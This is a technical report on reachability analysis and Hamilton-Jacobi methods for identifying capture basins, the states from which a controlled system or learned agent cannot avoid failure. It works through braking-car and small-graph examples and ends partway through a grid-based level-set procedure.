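# Reachability analysis and Hamilton-Jacobi methods for finding states from which a learned agent cannot avoid failure

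## States from which failure can no longer be avoided

Reachability analysis is a branch of control theory that determines which states a system can reach, and from where. For safety, engineers run it backward from the states that count as failure, such as a collision between two aircraft, to find every earlier state from which failure follows whatever the controller does. Mitchell (2007), in *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, asks which states are "doomed to become unsafe". For systems that move continuously, a standard tool is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation. Its solution, the value function, is zero or negative at exactly the doomed states.

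These states matter for learned agents because nobody lists them in advance. An engineer can usually define failure, but identifying the states that inevitably lead to it requires knowing the dynamics, the rule by which the system moves, and a learning agent starts without that knowledge.

### A car that can no longer stop

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) includes a drawing of two cars approaching a pedestrian. One has not yet hit the pedestrian, but it is so close and moving so fast that it will do so even if it brakes fully now. The other is further back and can slow down in time.

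The *state* is everything about the present that affects what comes next, here the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. An *action* is what the driver can do in one step, such as braking or accelerating, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *disturbance* is anything outside the driver's control that acts on the car within stated bounds, such as ice or wind. The *failure set* contains the states declared bad in advance, here every state in which the car and pedestrian touch.

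A car at speed $v$ that can decelerate at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. With $b = 8$ m/s², that is about 31 metres at 80 km/h and about 8 metres at 40 km/h. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the driver cannot swerve, a car at 40 km/h can stop in time, but a car at 80 km/h can no longer avoid a collision. If the road may be wet and braking could drop to 4 m/s², the safe distance has to be calculated for that worst case, which doubles it to about 62 metres at 80 km/h.

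Steven LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* shows the same pattern for a point mass moving along a line. At zero speed, only the collision states are doomed, and the doomed region grows with the square of the speed. A system without momentum has no doomed states beyond the collisions themselves. In more complex settings, the doomed region can have an unusual shape. LaValle imagines a small airplane that has flown into a cave of winding corridors. Every state inside the cave may be doomed, and in that case so is every state outside it from which the plane cannot avoid flying in. A car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley is trapped but not doomed, because it can stand still forever without hitting anything.

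### Three nested sets

Let time run in steps, and let $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, d_t)$ be the rule that gives the next state from the present state, the action and the disturbance. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the failure set. Three sets of starting states are easy to confuse:

$$\text{Basin} = \{s_0 : \text{for every policy, some allowed disturbance brings the system into } \mathcal{F}\}$$

$$\text{Fail}(\pi) = \{s_0 : \text{under the policy } \pi, \text{ some allowed disturbance brings the system into } \mathcal{F}\}$$

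$$\text{Reach} = \{s_0 : \text{for at least one policy, some allowed disturbance brings the system into } \mathcal{F}\}$$

$\text{Basin}$ is the *capture basin*, the main subject here. $\text{Fail}(\pi)$ is the *failure region* of one given policy. $\text{Reach}$ holds every state from which some choice of actions leads to failure, including deliberately bad choices. A state already in $\mathcal{F}$ belongs to all three. If every policy fails from a state, then $\pi$ fails from it, and if $\pi$ fails from it, then at least one policy does. So the sets nest:

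$$\mathcal{F} \subseteq \text{Basin} \subseteq \text{Fail}(\pi) \subseteq \text{Reach}$$

The car travelling at 80 km/h, 20 metres from the pedestrian, is in the capture basin. If the same car is 500 metres further back and its driver never brakes until the pedestrian is 20 metres away, it is in that driver's failure region but not in the capture basin, because a better driver would stop. A parked car pointing at the pedestrian is in neither set if the driver leaves it parked, but it is still in $\text{Reach}$ because somebody could start it and drive it into the pedestrian.

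The capture basin is the intersection of the failure regions of all policies. A state is therefore outside the basin if even one policy survives from it, but finding many policies that fail from a state doesn't prove it is inside, because an untested policy might survive. The complement of the basin is the *viability kernel*, or safe set, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever under any disturbance within the allowed bounds.

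The basin depends only on the dynamics, the failure set and the bounds on the disturbance, not on the reward. Training therefore changes only $\text{Fail}(\pi)$, which at best shrinks to the basin.

### The name, and the other names

The term "capture basin" comes from viability theory, where it has a different meaning. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) dates the field to 1976, when it began as an attempt to express the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* in mathematics. Chance is the set of directions in which the state may move, and necessity is the requirement that it stay inside a set of permitted states. The book gives an example with two starting points. All evolutions from the first break the constraints in finite time, while the second has one evolution that stays within the constraints and another that does not. In the terms above, and with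 no disturbance, the first point is in the capture basin and the second is only in $\text{Reach}$.

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) give the field's two central definitions in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*. The viability kernel of a constraint set is the set of states from which at least one solution stays inside the constraints forever. The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which at least one solution reaches the target in finite time without leaving the constraints. The target is usually a desirable region. For Kittel and colleagues, it can be a region where the economy and the climate both stay within limits. Bouhmady, Serhani and Raissi (2025), in *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies*, use a zone of good production and inventory levels.

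Taken literally, with the failure set as the target and the agent in control, that definition gives $\text{Reach}$, the set of all states from which the driver could hit the pedestrian by trying. The set studied here contains only the states from which every choice by the agent leads to failure. In viability theory, this set is the complement of the viability kernel of the non-failure states. Without disturbances, it is also called an absorption basin, the set of states from which all evolutions reach the target.

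The term "capture basin" does fit when there is an adversary. Mitchell's standard example is a game between two aircraft flying at equal speed, in which the pursuer steers for a collision and the evader steers away. For the pursuer, a collision is a target in the ordinary sense, and the pursuer's capture basin is the set of states from which it can force a collision however the evader steers. Wind and model error are treated as if an opponent chose them. When it matters who moves first, Mitchell gives the advantage to the disturbance.

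Kittel and colleagues also allow a system to cross the undesirable region and come back, which makes sense for an economy that can recover from a bad decade. Under the definitions above, the first entry into the failure set is final, which makes sense for failures such as collisions.

Other fields have named the same states independently. Roboticists call them inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states*, which introduced the concept, accounts for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward, Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but every sequence of actions leads to one. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) and *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) both divide states into unsafe, irrecoverable and safe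 ones. In all three papers "irrecoverable" excludes the failures themselves, so the capture basin is the irrecoverable states plus the failure set. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses "dead end" for a patient's state from which a bad outcome has probability 1 regardless of treatment. Hamilton-Jacobi papers usually use the *backward reachable tube*, or avoid tube, which is the set of states from which failure occurs within a given time limit whatever the agent does. The tube grows towards the capture basin as the time limit increases.

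The literature uses the word "safe" inconsistently, as Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. They call every state outside the failure set safe, so a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but not yet hit the ground is both "safe" and "unviable". Thomas and colleagues would call the same robot unsafe. In this report, "safe" always means outside the capture basin.

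### Working backward on five states

We can find the basin of a five-state graph by hand. F is the failure state, and there is no disturbance for now. From A the agent can only move back to A. From B it can move to A or C, from C to D or F, and from D only to F. The procedure starts with the failure set. Each round adds every state whose moves all lead into the set so far, and the procedure stops when a round adds nothing.

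| Round | Set after the round | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F is the failure set |
| 1 | D, F | the only move from D is to F |
| 2 | C, D, F | both moves from C now lead into the set |
| 3 | C, D, F | B can still move to A, and A stays at A |

The capture basin consists of C, D and F. C is not added in round 1, although one of its moves leads straight to F, because another leads to D, which has not yet been added.

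The round in which a state joins is also the number of steps for which the agent can delay failure from it. The agent can delay failure for one step from D and for two steps from C, by going through D. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* uses this count to call a state $k$-irrecoverable if failure is certain within $k$ steps regardless of control. The largest delay over the basin is the *maximum delay*, $H^*$, which is 2 in this graph. Methods that search a few steps ahead depend on $H^*$ being small.

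B shows the difference between the basin and a policy's failure region. A policy that picks C at B fails from B, so its failure region is B, C, D and F, which here equals $\text{Reach}$. A policy that picks A at B has the failure region C, D and F, which is the basin. An observer who watched only the first policy would see every run from B end in F and might well conclude, wrongly, that failure is unavoidable from B.

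Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, find the safe set by trimming instead of growing the basin. Their algorithm begins with all pairs of a state and an action that do not fail at once. It deletes each pair that leads to a state with no remaining pair, and repeats until nothing changes. On the five-state graph, the starting pairs are A to A, B to A, B to C, and C to D. The algorithm deletes C to D first, because no pair starts from D. That leaves C with no pairs, so it deletes B to C next. The surviving pairs, A to A and B to A, give both the safe states and the actions that keep the agent among them. For the simple models of running that Heim and Spröwitz studied, with one decision per stride, the trimming removed almost nothing. Nearly every action that avoided a fall on the next stride also left a way to avoid falling on every later stride. Trimming removes more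 in other systems, such as the car.

With disturbances, a state joins the set if, for every action, some allowed disturbance leads into the set. Suppose a gust at B can turn a move towards A into a move to C. Then neither action at B is certain to keep the agent out of the set, so B joins in round 3 and the maximum delay rises to 3.

If the gust comes only one time in ten, the definitions classify B differently. B is in the basin under the worst-case definition, but it is not a dead end under the definition in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, because a bad outcome is not certain. Eisele and colleagues count a state as viable if some policy avoids failure over a finite horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$. The best policy from B succeeds with probability 0.9, so B is viable for $\delta = 0.2$ and unviable for $\delta = 0.05$. They describe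 unviable states as ones where failure is unavoidable with high probability, but their formula is looser, since it can count a state with a 90 per cent chance of survival as unviable. They keep the horizon finite because their noise is unbounded, which rules out guarantees for all time. The worst-case definition needs stated bounds on the noise for the same reason.

### Errors in two directions

An estimate of the capture basin can contain two kinds of error. An *optimistic error* classifies a state inside the basin as safe, which leads to crashes. A *conservative error* places a state in the basin when the agent could still avoid failure from there. This reduces performance, and if the estimate is conservative enough, the agent is left with no permitted movement.

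Several natural shortcuts err in a predictable direction. Treating only the failure set as dangerous is optimistic because it misses C and D. Stopping the backward computation after one round is also optimistic because it misses C, and in general a time limit shorter than $H^*$ leaves out the states that fail slowest. Using one policy's exact failure region in place of the basin can only err conservatively. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) tries to remove that conservatism by training a separate recovery policy solely to minimise future safety costs. The method evaluates states by what this policy can achieve, independently of the task policy. At B, it would account for the move to A even if the task policy kept choosing C. An imperfect recovery policy still leaves some conservative error, and a learned estimate of its performance can err in either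 direction.

Ruling out each of the two errors also takes a different kind of proof. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines an inevitable collision state as one where every feasible path, however long, passes through a forbidden state. If there is no disturbance, a single collision-free path that continues forever, such as one ending in a circle the aircraft can repeat, therefore proves a state safe. Proving a state doomed requires showing that every feasible path reaches a forbidden state. LaValle wrote in his textbook that there was then no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lay in the region of inevitable collision. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* finds that most of the approximations roboticists had proposed were either overly conservative or lacked proper guarantees.

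### Why reward training can lead into the basin

An agent may fail up to $H^*$ steps after the mistake that put it in the basin. When the car passes the 31-metre mark at 80 km/h, it still has open road ahead, and its reward for making good time is the same as a moment earlier.

In the five-state graph, an agent that maximises total reward can prefer a route that ends in failure. Let the moves from B to C and from C to D each earn a reward of 1, let the move from D to F incur a penalty $p$, and let all moves to A earn nothing. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the route through the basin is worth $1 + 0.9 - 0.81p$, and the safe route is worth 0. A penalty of 2 would cancel the two rewards without discounting, but with discounting the route through the basin is still worth 0.28. The safe route is better only if the penalty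 is above about 2.35.

Thomas and colleagues work out how large a penalty has to be in general. Suppose that an agent which has failed receives $-C$ at every step from then on. The best that an action into the basin can bring is the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. The worst that a safe action can bring, if the agent stays safe afterwards, is the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action wins in every case if

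$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The required penalty $C$ grows exponentially with the delay before failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must be about 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps, and 151 for 500 steps. A designer who doesn't know $H^*$ may set the penalty too low, and entering the basin may then be optimal.

A large enough penalty determines only what the optimal policy does, and an agent in training does not have that policy yet. Thomas and colleagues note that methods that learn without a model of the dynamics must run into some failures before they learn to avoid them. The agent observes each failure at F, although the decision at B caused it, so it has to carry the penalty back one state at a time. Many methods also treat safety as a soft constraint, a limit on average cost, which Eisele and colleagues judge to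 ensure safety only in expectation. A policy can keep to such a limit and still enter the basin on a small share of its runs.

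## The Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the capture basin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability scores a run by its worst moment, rather than by the sum of rewards over time as in reinforcement learning. A car whose closest distance to a wall is 20 metres scores 20, and a car that hits the wall scores zero or less.

### The smallest margin the agent can secure

The score requires a *safety margin* $l(s)$, a number for each state that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the car, we can use the distance to the wall. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that a suitable function always exists, because the distance to the edge of the failure set, made negative inside the set, is one.

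The *value function* $V(s,t)$ is the smallest safety margin between time $t$ and an end time $T$, starting from state $s$, when the agent acts to maximize that minimum against the worst allowed disturbance. If $V(s,t)$ is zero or negative, the agent cannot avoid failure before $T$. The states where this holds form the backward reachable tube for the horizon $H = T - t$. Replacing $l$ with another function that has the same sign at every state would change the values of $V$ but not the tube.

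We can reproduce the earlier rounds on the five-state graph by computing a value for each state. In this example, A has a margin of 3, B and C have margins of 2, D has a margin of 1 and F has a margin of −1. With no steps left, a state's value is its margin. With each additional step, its value is the smaller of its margin and the highest value, with one fewer step left, among the states the agent can move to.

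| Steps left | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

$V$ turns negative at D after one step and at C after two, the same steps at which they joined the set before. On a graph, a list of doomed states would work just as well. A continuous system has infinitely many states, so they can't be listed, but the edge of the tube is the surface where $V = 0$. Mitchell counts it as an advantage that such surfaces merge and separate automatically as the set changes shape.

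### Deriving the equation from a short time step

Let the state now move continuously, with $\dot s = f(s,a,d)$ giving its rate of change under the action $a$ and the disturbance $d$. (Control papers usually write $u$ for the action.) Take a short step of length $h$. The smallest margin between $t$ and $T$ occurs either during the step or after it. After the step the system is at $s(t+h)$, and the best the agent can secure from there is $V(s(t+h),t+h)$. Therefore

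$$V(s,t) = \max_a \min_d \, \min\Big\{ \min_{\tau \in [t,\,t+h]} l(s(\tau)),\; V(s(t+h),\,t+h) \Big\}$$

This is the dynamic programming principle for the smallest margin. Bansal, in *Introduction to Reachability*, derives the equation of ordinary optimal control, where costs add up, by expanding the value after the step to first order. The same expansion works here:

$$V(s(t+h),\,t+h) \approx V(s,t) + h\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d)\right)$$

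Since the minimum includes the present moment, $V$ can never exceed $l$. It also includes everything after the step, so $V$ cannot fall during the step if both sides play their best, and the bracket is then zero or positive. If $V$ is below $l$, the smallest margin still lies ahead. In that case $V$ stays constant during a short enough step, and the bracket is exactly zero. So $l - V$ and the bracket are never negative, and at least one of them is always zero:

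$$\min\Big\{\, l(s) - V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(s,T) = l(s)$$

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*. The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest, and $f$ is the velocity of the state, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the motion changes $V$. The agent picks the action that maximizes this rate, and the disturbance lowers it. The derivative $\partial V/\partial t$ is the rate at which $V$ changes at a fixed state as the end time approaches. It is never negative when the dynamics and the failure set stay fixed, because less remaining time leaves fewer chances to fail. A solver starts from the condition at $T$ and works backward in time.

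The expression $\max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f$ is called the Hamiltonian. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) notes that the dynamics enter the equation only through the Hamiltonian. Any error in the model of the dynamics therefore affects the computed basin only through this term.

### Failures that the trajectory leaves again

Suppose a car without brakes is travelling at 20 m/s and a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. The car hits the pedestrian after one second, and after three seconds it is 40 metres past them. If we scored this run only by its margin at $T = 3$ seconds, it would look safe.

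Scoring only the final state gives the *backward reachable set*, the states from which the system is in the failure set at exactly time $T$. Its equation is the one above without the outer minimum and the term $l - V$. Safety analysis needs the tube, which also includes states from which the system enters the failure set and then leaves it. The outer minimum includes these states by keeping $V$ at or below $l$ at all times. Every state in the failure set then has a value of zero or less, even if the trajectory later leaves the set, and the backward computation extends this to every earlier state from which the agent cannot avoid failure.

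Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that this approach is correct by giving the disturbance an extra power. It may freeze the system whenever the agent tries to drive out of the failure set. Freezing amounts to multiplying $f$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that the disturbance chooses. It will choose 0 whenever the motion would raise $V$, so the equation becomes

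$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\; \max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d)\Big\} = 0$$

For a failure set that does not move, this equation has the same solution as the variational inequality. The course text *HJ reachability* likewise explains that taking the minimum with zero holds $V$ fixed where the motion would increase it and lets $V$ decrease where the motion decreases it.

Two earlier formulations by members of the same group show that this is easy to get wrong. One restricted the Hamiltonian only inside the failure set, which could make the solution discontinuous and therefore hard to compute accurately. The other took the minimum over time in a separate step at the end. It worked numerically but turned out to be unsound for some problems with non-convex sets.

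### Who may react to whom

In $\max_a \min_d$, the agent chooses its action first, and the disturbance then takes the worst value for that action. The order can change the result. Suppose a car moves sideways at the rate $a \cdot d$, where the driver picks $a$ between −1 and 1 and a fault can set $d$ to 1 or −1, reversing the steering. A driver who must choose first can guarantee only a rate of 0, by not steering, while a driver who knew $d$ could always achieve a rate of 1. When the action and disturbance add, as with an engine pushing against the wind, both orders give the same result.

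The full definition of $V$ makes the disturbance a strategy $\beta$, a rule that turns the agent's actions into a disturbance:

$$V(s,t) = \inf_{\beta}\, \sup_{a(\cdot)}\, \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(s(\tau)), \qquad d = \beta[a]$$

The disturbance's strategy $\beta$ must be *nonanticipative*, meaning that if two plans of action agree up to some moment, $\beta$ must respond to both in the same way up to that moment. Its response can depend on the agent's present action but not on future ones. The infimum over $\beta$ is outermost because $\beta$ is fixed in advance, and the agent can work out how it will respond to any plan.

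Mitchell and colleagues compare this arrangement with three others. If both sides fixed their whole plans in advance, the result would have little bearing on a controller that reacts to what happens. A disturbance that knew the agent's future actions would be unrealistically strong. Letting both sides see only the current state would match a real controller most closely, but that arrangement is harder to turn into an equation. The nonanticipative value is never higher than the value with state feedback, so any error from using it is conservative, meaning that it can enlarge the estimated basin but cannot shrink it.

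Wind does not react to the driver's inputs, but Bansal and colleagues justify assuming that the disturbance does by noting that, among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller does. A guarantee has to cover that disturbance too.

A larger source of conservatism is that the disturbance may change at every instant. If an engineer does not know the exact mass of an aircraft and treats it as a disturbance, the calculation allows the mass to jump during the flight. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can be too pessimistic for quantities that are constant or change slowly. Narrower bounds on the disturbance make the basin smaller, but the guarantee no longer covers disturbances outside them.

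### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that $V$ has a gradient, which is not true everywhere. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, a car slightly off centre does best to swerve towards the side it is already on. On the centre line, swerving left and swerving right are equally good, and $V$ can have a crease there, with a different slope on each side.

It isn't enough to ask that the equation hold wherever a gradient exists, because wrong functions can pass that test. Take a boat without an engine that drifts along a channel at up to 1 m/s in either direction. The water under its keel is 0.5 metres deep at position $x = 0$ and gets deeper by one metre for every metre to either side, so $l(x) = 0.5 + |x|$. The boat can never run aground. With $H$ seconds to go, the worst current can carry it $H$ metres towards the shallowest point, and the true value is

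$$V = 0.5 + \max\{|x| - H,\, 0\}$$

The function $W = 0.5 + |x| - H$ has the correct values at the end time and satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kink, $x = 0$. But when $H > 0.5$, $W$ is negative near $x = 0$, which would put the boat in a capture basin even though there is no failure state to reach.

A *viscosity solution* must also pass a test at the kinks, which uses smooth functions that touch the candidate at a point from below or above. If a function touches from below, putting its derivatives into the left side of the equation must give zero or less. If it touches from above, the result must be zero or more. The function $0.5 - H$ touches $W$ from below at $x = 0$. It is flat in $x$ and rises at a rate of 1 as time passes, so the term with the derivatives equals 1, while $l - W$ equals $H$. The smaller of these is positive, so $W$ fails the test, which the true $V$ passes.

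Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions in the early 1980s. The name comes from an older technique that adds a small smoothing term, like friction in a fluid, and shrinks it to zero. Mitchell and colleagues showed that the viscosity solution of their equation describes exactly the states from which the disturbance can force failure in the given time. Under their assumptions, this solution is continuous in state and time, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that it is not differentiable everywhere.

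### The basin and the best avoiding action

Once $V$ is known, its sign identifies the tube and its gradient gives the action. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same equation and computes the best action as

$$a^*(s,t) = \arg\max_a \min_d \nabla V(s,t) \cdot f(s,a,d)$$

If the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a braking force does, the best action is usually at one of its limits. *HJ reachability* explains that the score does not penalize effort, so there is no reason to avoid full braking or steering.

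Papers differ on how to classify states where $V$ is exactly zero. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* includes them in the tube, as this report does, while *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* counts them as safe. For the car, this choice determines whether stopping with the bumper just touching the wall counts as a crash.

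The margin function $V$ is also useful outside the basin. It falls gradually as the state approaches the basin, so a controller can use its gradient to keep away. An older method computes the shortest time in which the disturbance can force failure, but that time is the same constant everywhere outside the reachable set, so it gives a controller no guidance there. Mitchell and colleagues stress that safety work needs guidance in these states at least as much as inside the set, because the right action can still prevent failure there.

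As the horizon grows, $V$ at each state can only fall or stay the same, and the tube grows towards the capture basin. If $V$ stops changing, $\partial V/\partial t$ is zero and the equation becomes *stationary*:

$$\min\Big\{\, l(s) - V(s),\;\; \max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d) \Big\} = 0$$

### The braking car over an unlimited horizon

A car is $x$ metres from a wall and approaches it at speed $v$. The driver can brake at any rate $a$ up to 5 m/s² and cannot reverse. The distance shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed falls at the rate $a$, so $f = (-v, -a)$. The margin is the distance, $l = x$.

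The stopping distance $v^2/2b$ with $b = 5$ suggests

$$V(x,v) = x - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The slope of this function is 1 in $x$ and $-v/5$ in $v$, so the Hamiltonian is

$$\max_{a \le 5}\left(-v + \frac{v}{5}\,a\right) = -v + v = 0$$

The maximum is zero, at $a = 5$. The other term, $l - V = v^2/10$, is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero for every $v \ge 0$ and the stationary equation holds. At 20 m/s, $V = x - 40$, so the basin extends 40 metres from the wall.

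The value is the gap that will remain when the car has stopped if it brakes fully. A car 60 metres away at 20 m/s has a value of 20. After two seconds of full braking it is 30 metres away at 10 m/s, and the value is still 20. After four seconds it has stopped 20 metres from the wall. The expression inside the maximum also gives the rate at which the value changes under any other control. At 20 m/s, half braking reduces the value by 10 metres per second and coasting reduces it by 20. A driver 60 metres away at that speed can therefore coast for just under one second before entering the basin.

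Suppose the road can reduce braking to between 80 and 100 per cent of normal, so that full braking may give only 4 m/s². The worst-case disturbance is always 80 per cent, and the driver still brakes fully. The same calculation with 4 in place of 5 gives $V = x - v^2/8$, and at 20 m/s the basin reaches 50 metres. A car at 45 metres is now in the basin, although on a dry road it would stop with 5 metres to spare. Because the driver would brake fully at any level of grip, it makes no difference here whether the driver or the disturbance acts first.

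At speeds up to 20 m/s, the car can stop within four seconds on the dry road, so $V$ stops changing once the horizon reaches four seconds. A shorter horizon misses part of the basin, as explained in the section on searching a few steps ahead.

Subtracting a constant $c > 0$ from $V$ gives another solution of the stationary equation. The slopes stay the same, so the Hamiltonian is still zero, and $l - V$ becomes $v^2/10 + c$, which is positive. With $c = 10$, the new function wrongly puts a car parked 5 metres from the wall in the basin. The function is smooth, so the test at kinks doesn't exclude it. The correct solution is the largest, with $c = 0$, and a backward computation that starts from $V = l$ arrives at it. A method that only checks whether the stationary equation holds can produce a wrong solution.

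The limit of $V$ as the horizon goes to infinity can also be discontinuous. For example, a pencil balanced exactly upright on its tip, with nothing to steady it, stays up forever. From any tilt it eventually falls, and it takes longer to fall when the tilt is smaller. For every finite horizon, $V$ changes continuously with the tilt, but in the limit it is positive at the upright position and negative at every nonzero tilt.

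*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) cites both problems, discontinuity and non-uniqueness, as the reason for adding a discount factor. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proves that a discounted equation has a unique bounded continuous viscosity solution even over an infinite horizon. The section on neural networks discusses discounting further, since it matters most for learned value functions.

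### From pursuit games to one equation for several tasks

Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of differential games in the 1950s, worked out capture regions for pursuit games like the one between the two aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues trace their method to this work. They used viscosity solutions to add a proof for general nonlinear dynamics and a form of the equation that computers can solve accurately.

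Many tasks require reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, as when an aircraft has to get to the runway without hitting anything. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) formulated this problem for nonlinear dynamics with two opposing players. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extended the approach to moving targets and obstacles. Earlier methods had handled motion by treating time as an extra state variable, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. The 2014 paper avoided the extra variable by putting both the target and the obstacles directly into the equation.

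Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, show that five standard problems, including reach, avoid and reach-avoid, are special cases of one. The agent succeeds if it reaches a target by time $T$, or if it is in a given end region at time $T$. In both cases it must not fail before then. Let $r$ be positive inside the target and $e$ positive inside the end region. The equation is

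$$\min\Big\{ l - V,\; \max\Big\{ r - V,\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f \Big\}\Big\} = 0$$

with $V = \min\{l, \max\{r, e\}\}$ at time $T$. Removing the target by setting $r = -\infty$, and making $e$ at least as large as $l$, gives back the equation for the capture basin. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the general problem has exactly one viscosity solution.

One of their examples shows that solving the reach-avoid problem and the end-region problem separately and taking the better value can make a conservative error, counting a state as lost when the agent can always succeed from it. A point starts at −2 on a line and moves for four seconds at a velocity $a + d$, where the agent chooses $a$ between 0 and 1 and the disturbance chooses $d$ between −1 and 1. The agent succeeds if the point enters the interval from −1 to 1 at any time, or if it is below 1 at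 the end. The disturbance can keep the point out of the interval by pushing left, or carry it above 1 by pushing right. The agent therefore cannot guarantee either outcome alone, and the state counts as lost in both separate problems. But the point cannot get above 1 without crossing the interval, so the agent always achieves one outcome or the other.

An engineer can also use the end region to link calculations for successive phases, by using the value function of a later phase as $e$ for an earlier one. Hirsch and colleagues do this for a patient who receives two drugs by infusion in three sessions with breaks between them, so the dynamics change abruptly at known times. They cover only finite horizons and leave the infinite horizon to later work.

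### What the guarantee assumes

If $V(s) > 0$ for the exact infinite-horizon value function and the agent takes the best avoiding action, it never fails under any allowed disturbance. This result is about a model, and applying it to a real system depends on four assumptions. In the braking car, each assumption can fail in a way that makes the car seem safer than it is.

The calculation assumes that the dynamics are known. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² in the model, but its worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². If the car is 45 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s, the calculation gives a margin of 5 metres, but the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s. Engineers can include such model error in the disturbance, which makes the basin larger.

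The calculation assumes that the disturbance stays within its bounds. For a wet road, it assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s² or more, so it classifies a state 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s as safe. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop and will hit the wall. Bounds that are too wide produce conservative errors, in which safe states are classified as unsafe.

*The agent observes the state.* If the speedometer shows 18 m/s when the car is doing 20, the computed stopping distance is 32.4 metres instead of 40. At 36 metres, the car appears to have 3.6 metres to spare but is already in the basin.

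The margins are correct only if the failure set is correct. If a pedestrian is standing 15 metres in front of the wall and the failure set contains only the wall, every margin is 15 metres too large. Solving the equation more accurately will not reveal the omission.

The proofs also limit how the rates of change can behave. Mitchell and colleagues require them to be bounded and to vary smoothly enough with the state that each starting point and choice of inputs gives a single trajectory. Hirsch and colleagues later relaxed the bound, allowing the rates to grow in proportion to the size of the state. Since a car's distance changes at a rate equal to its speed, this means a model of the car no longer needs a top speed.

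Bansal and colleagues describe a way to relax the assumption that the dynamics are known in advance. A safety controller starts with cautious bounds on the model error and updates them as data arrive. It overrides the learning algorithm when this is needed to maintain the computed guarantee, or when new observations reduce confidence in that guarantee. In their account, a quadrotor learned to fly this way without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. This guarantee combines worst-case analysis with probability, so it is weaker than the exact one.

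## Computing the basin on a grid

The braking car has a formula for its capture basin, but most systems don't. For those, engineers solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation numerically, storing $V$ at the points of a grid over the states. This introduces numerical errors, which can be optimistic or conservative, on top of any errors in the model.

### The level-set method step by step

A *level-set method* represents a set by a function that is zero on the set's edge, and moves the edge by updating the function. Take a system with one state variable, a grid spacing of $\Delta x$ and backward time steps of length $\Delta\tau$. Write $R(p) = \max_a \min_d p \cdot f$ for the Hamiltonian at slope $p$. The method has five steps:

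1. Set $V_i = l_i$ at every grid point $i$.
2. Estimate the slope on both sides of each point, $p^- = (V_i - V_{i-1})/\Delta x$ and $p^+ = (V_{i+1} - V_i)/\Delta x$.
3. Evaluate the Hamiltonian at the average slope and add a correction:
$$\hat R_i = R\left(\frac{p^- + p^+}{2}\right) + \alpha\,\frac{p^+ - p^-}{2}$$
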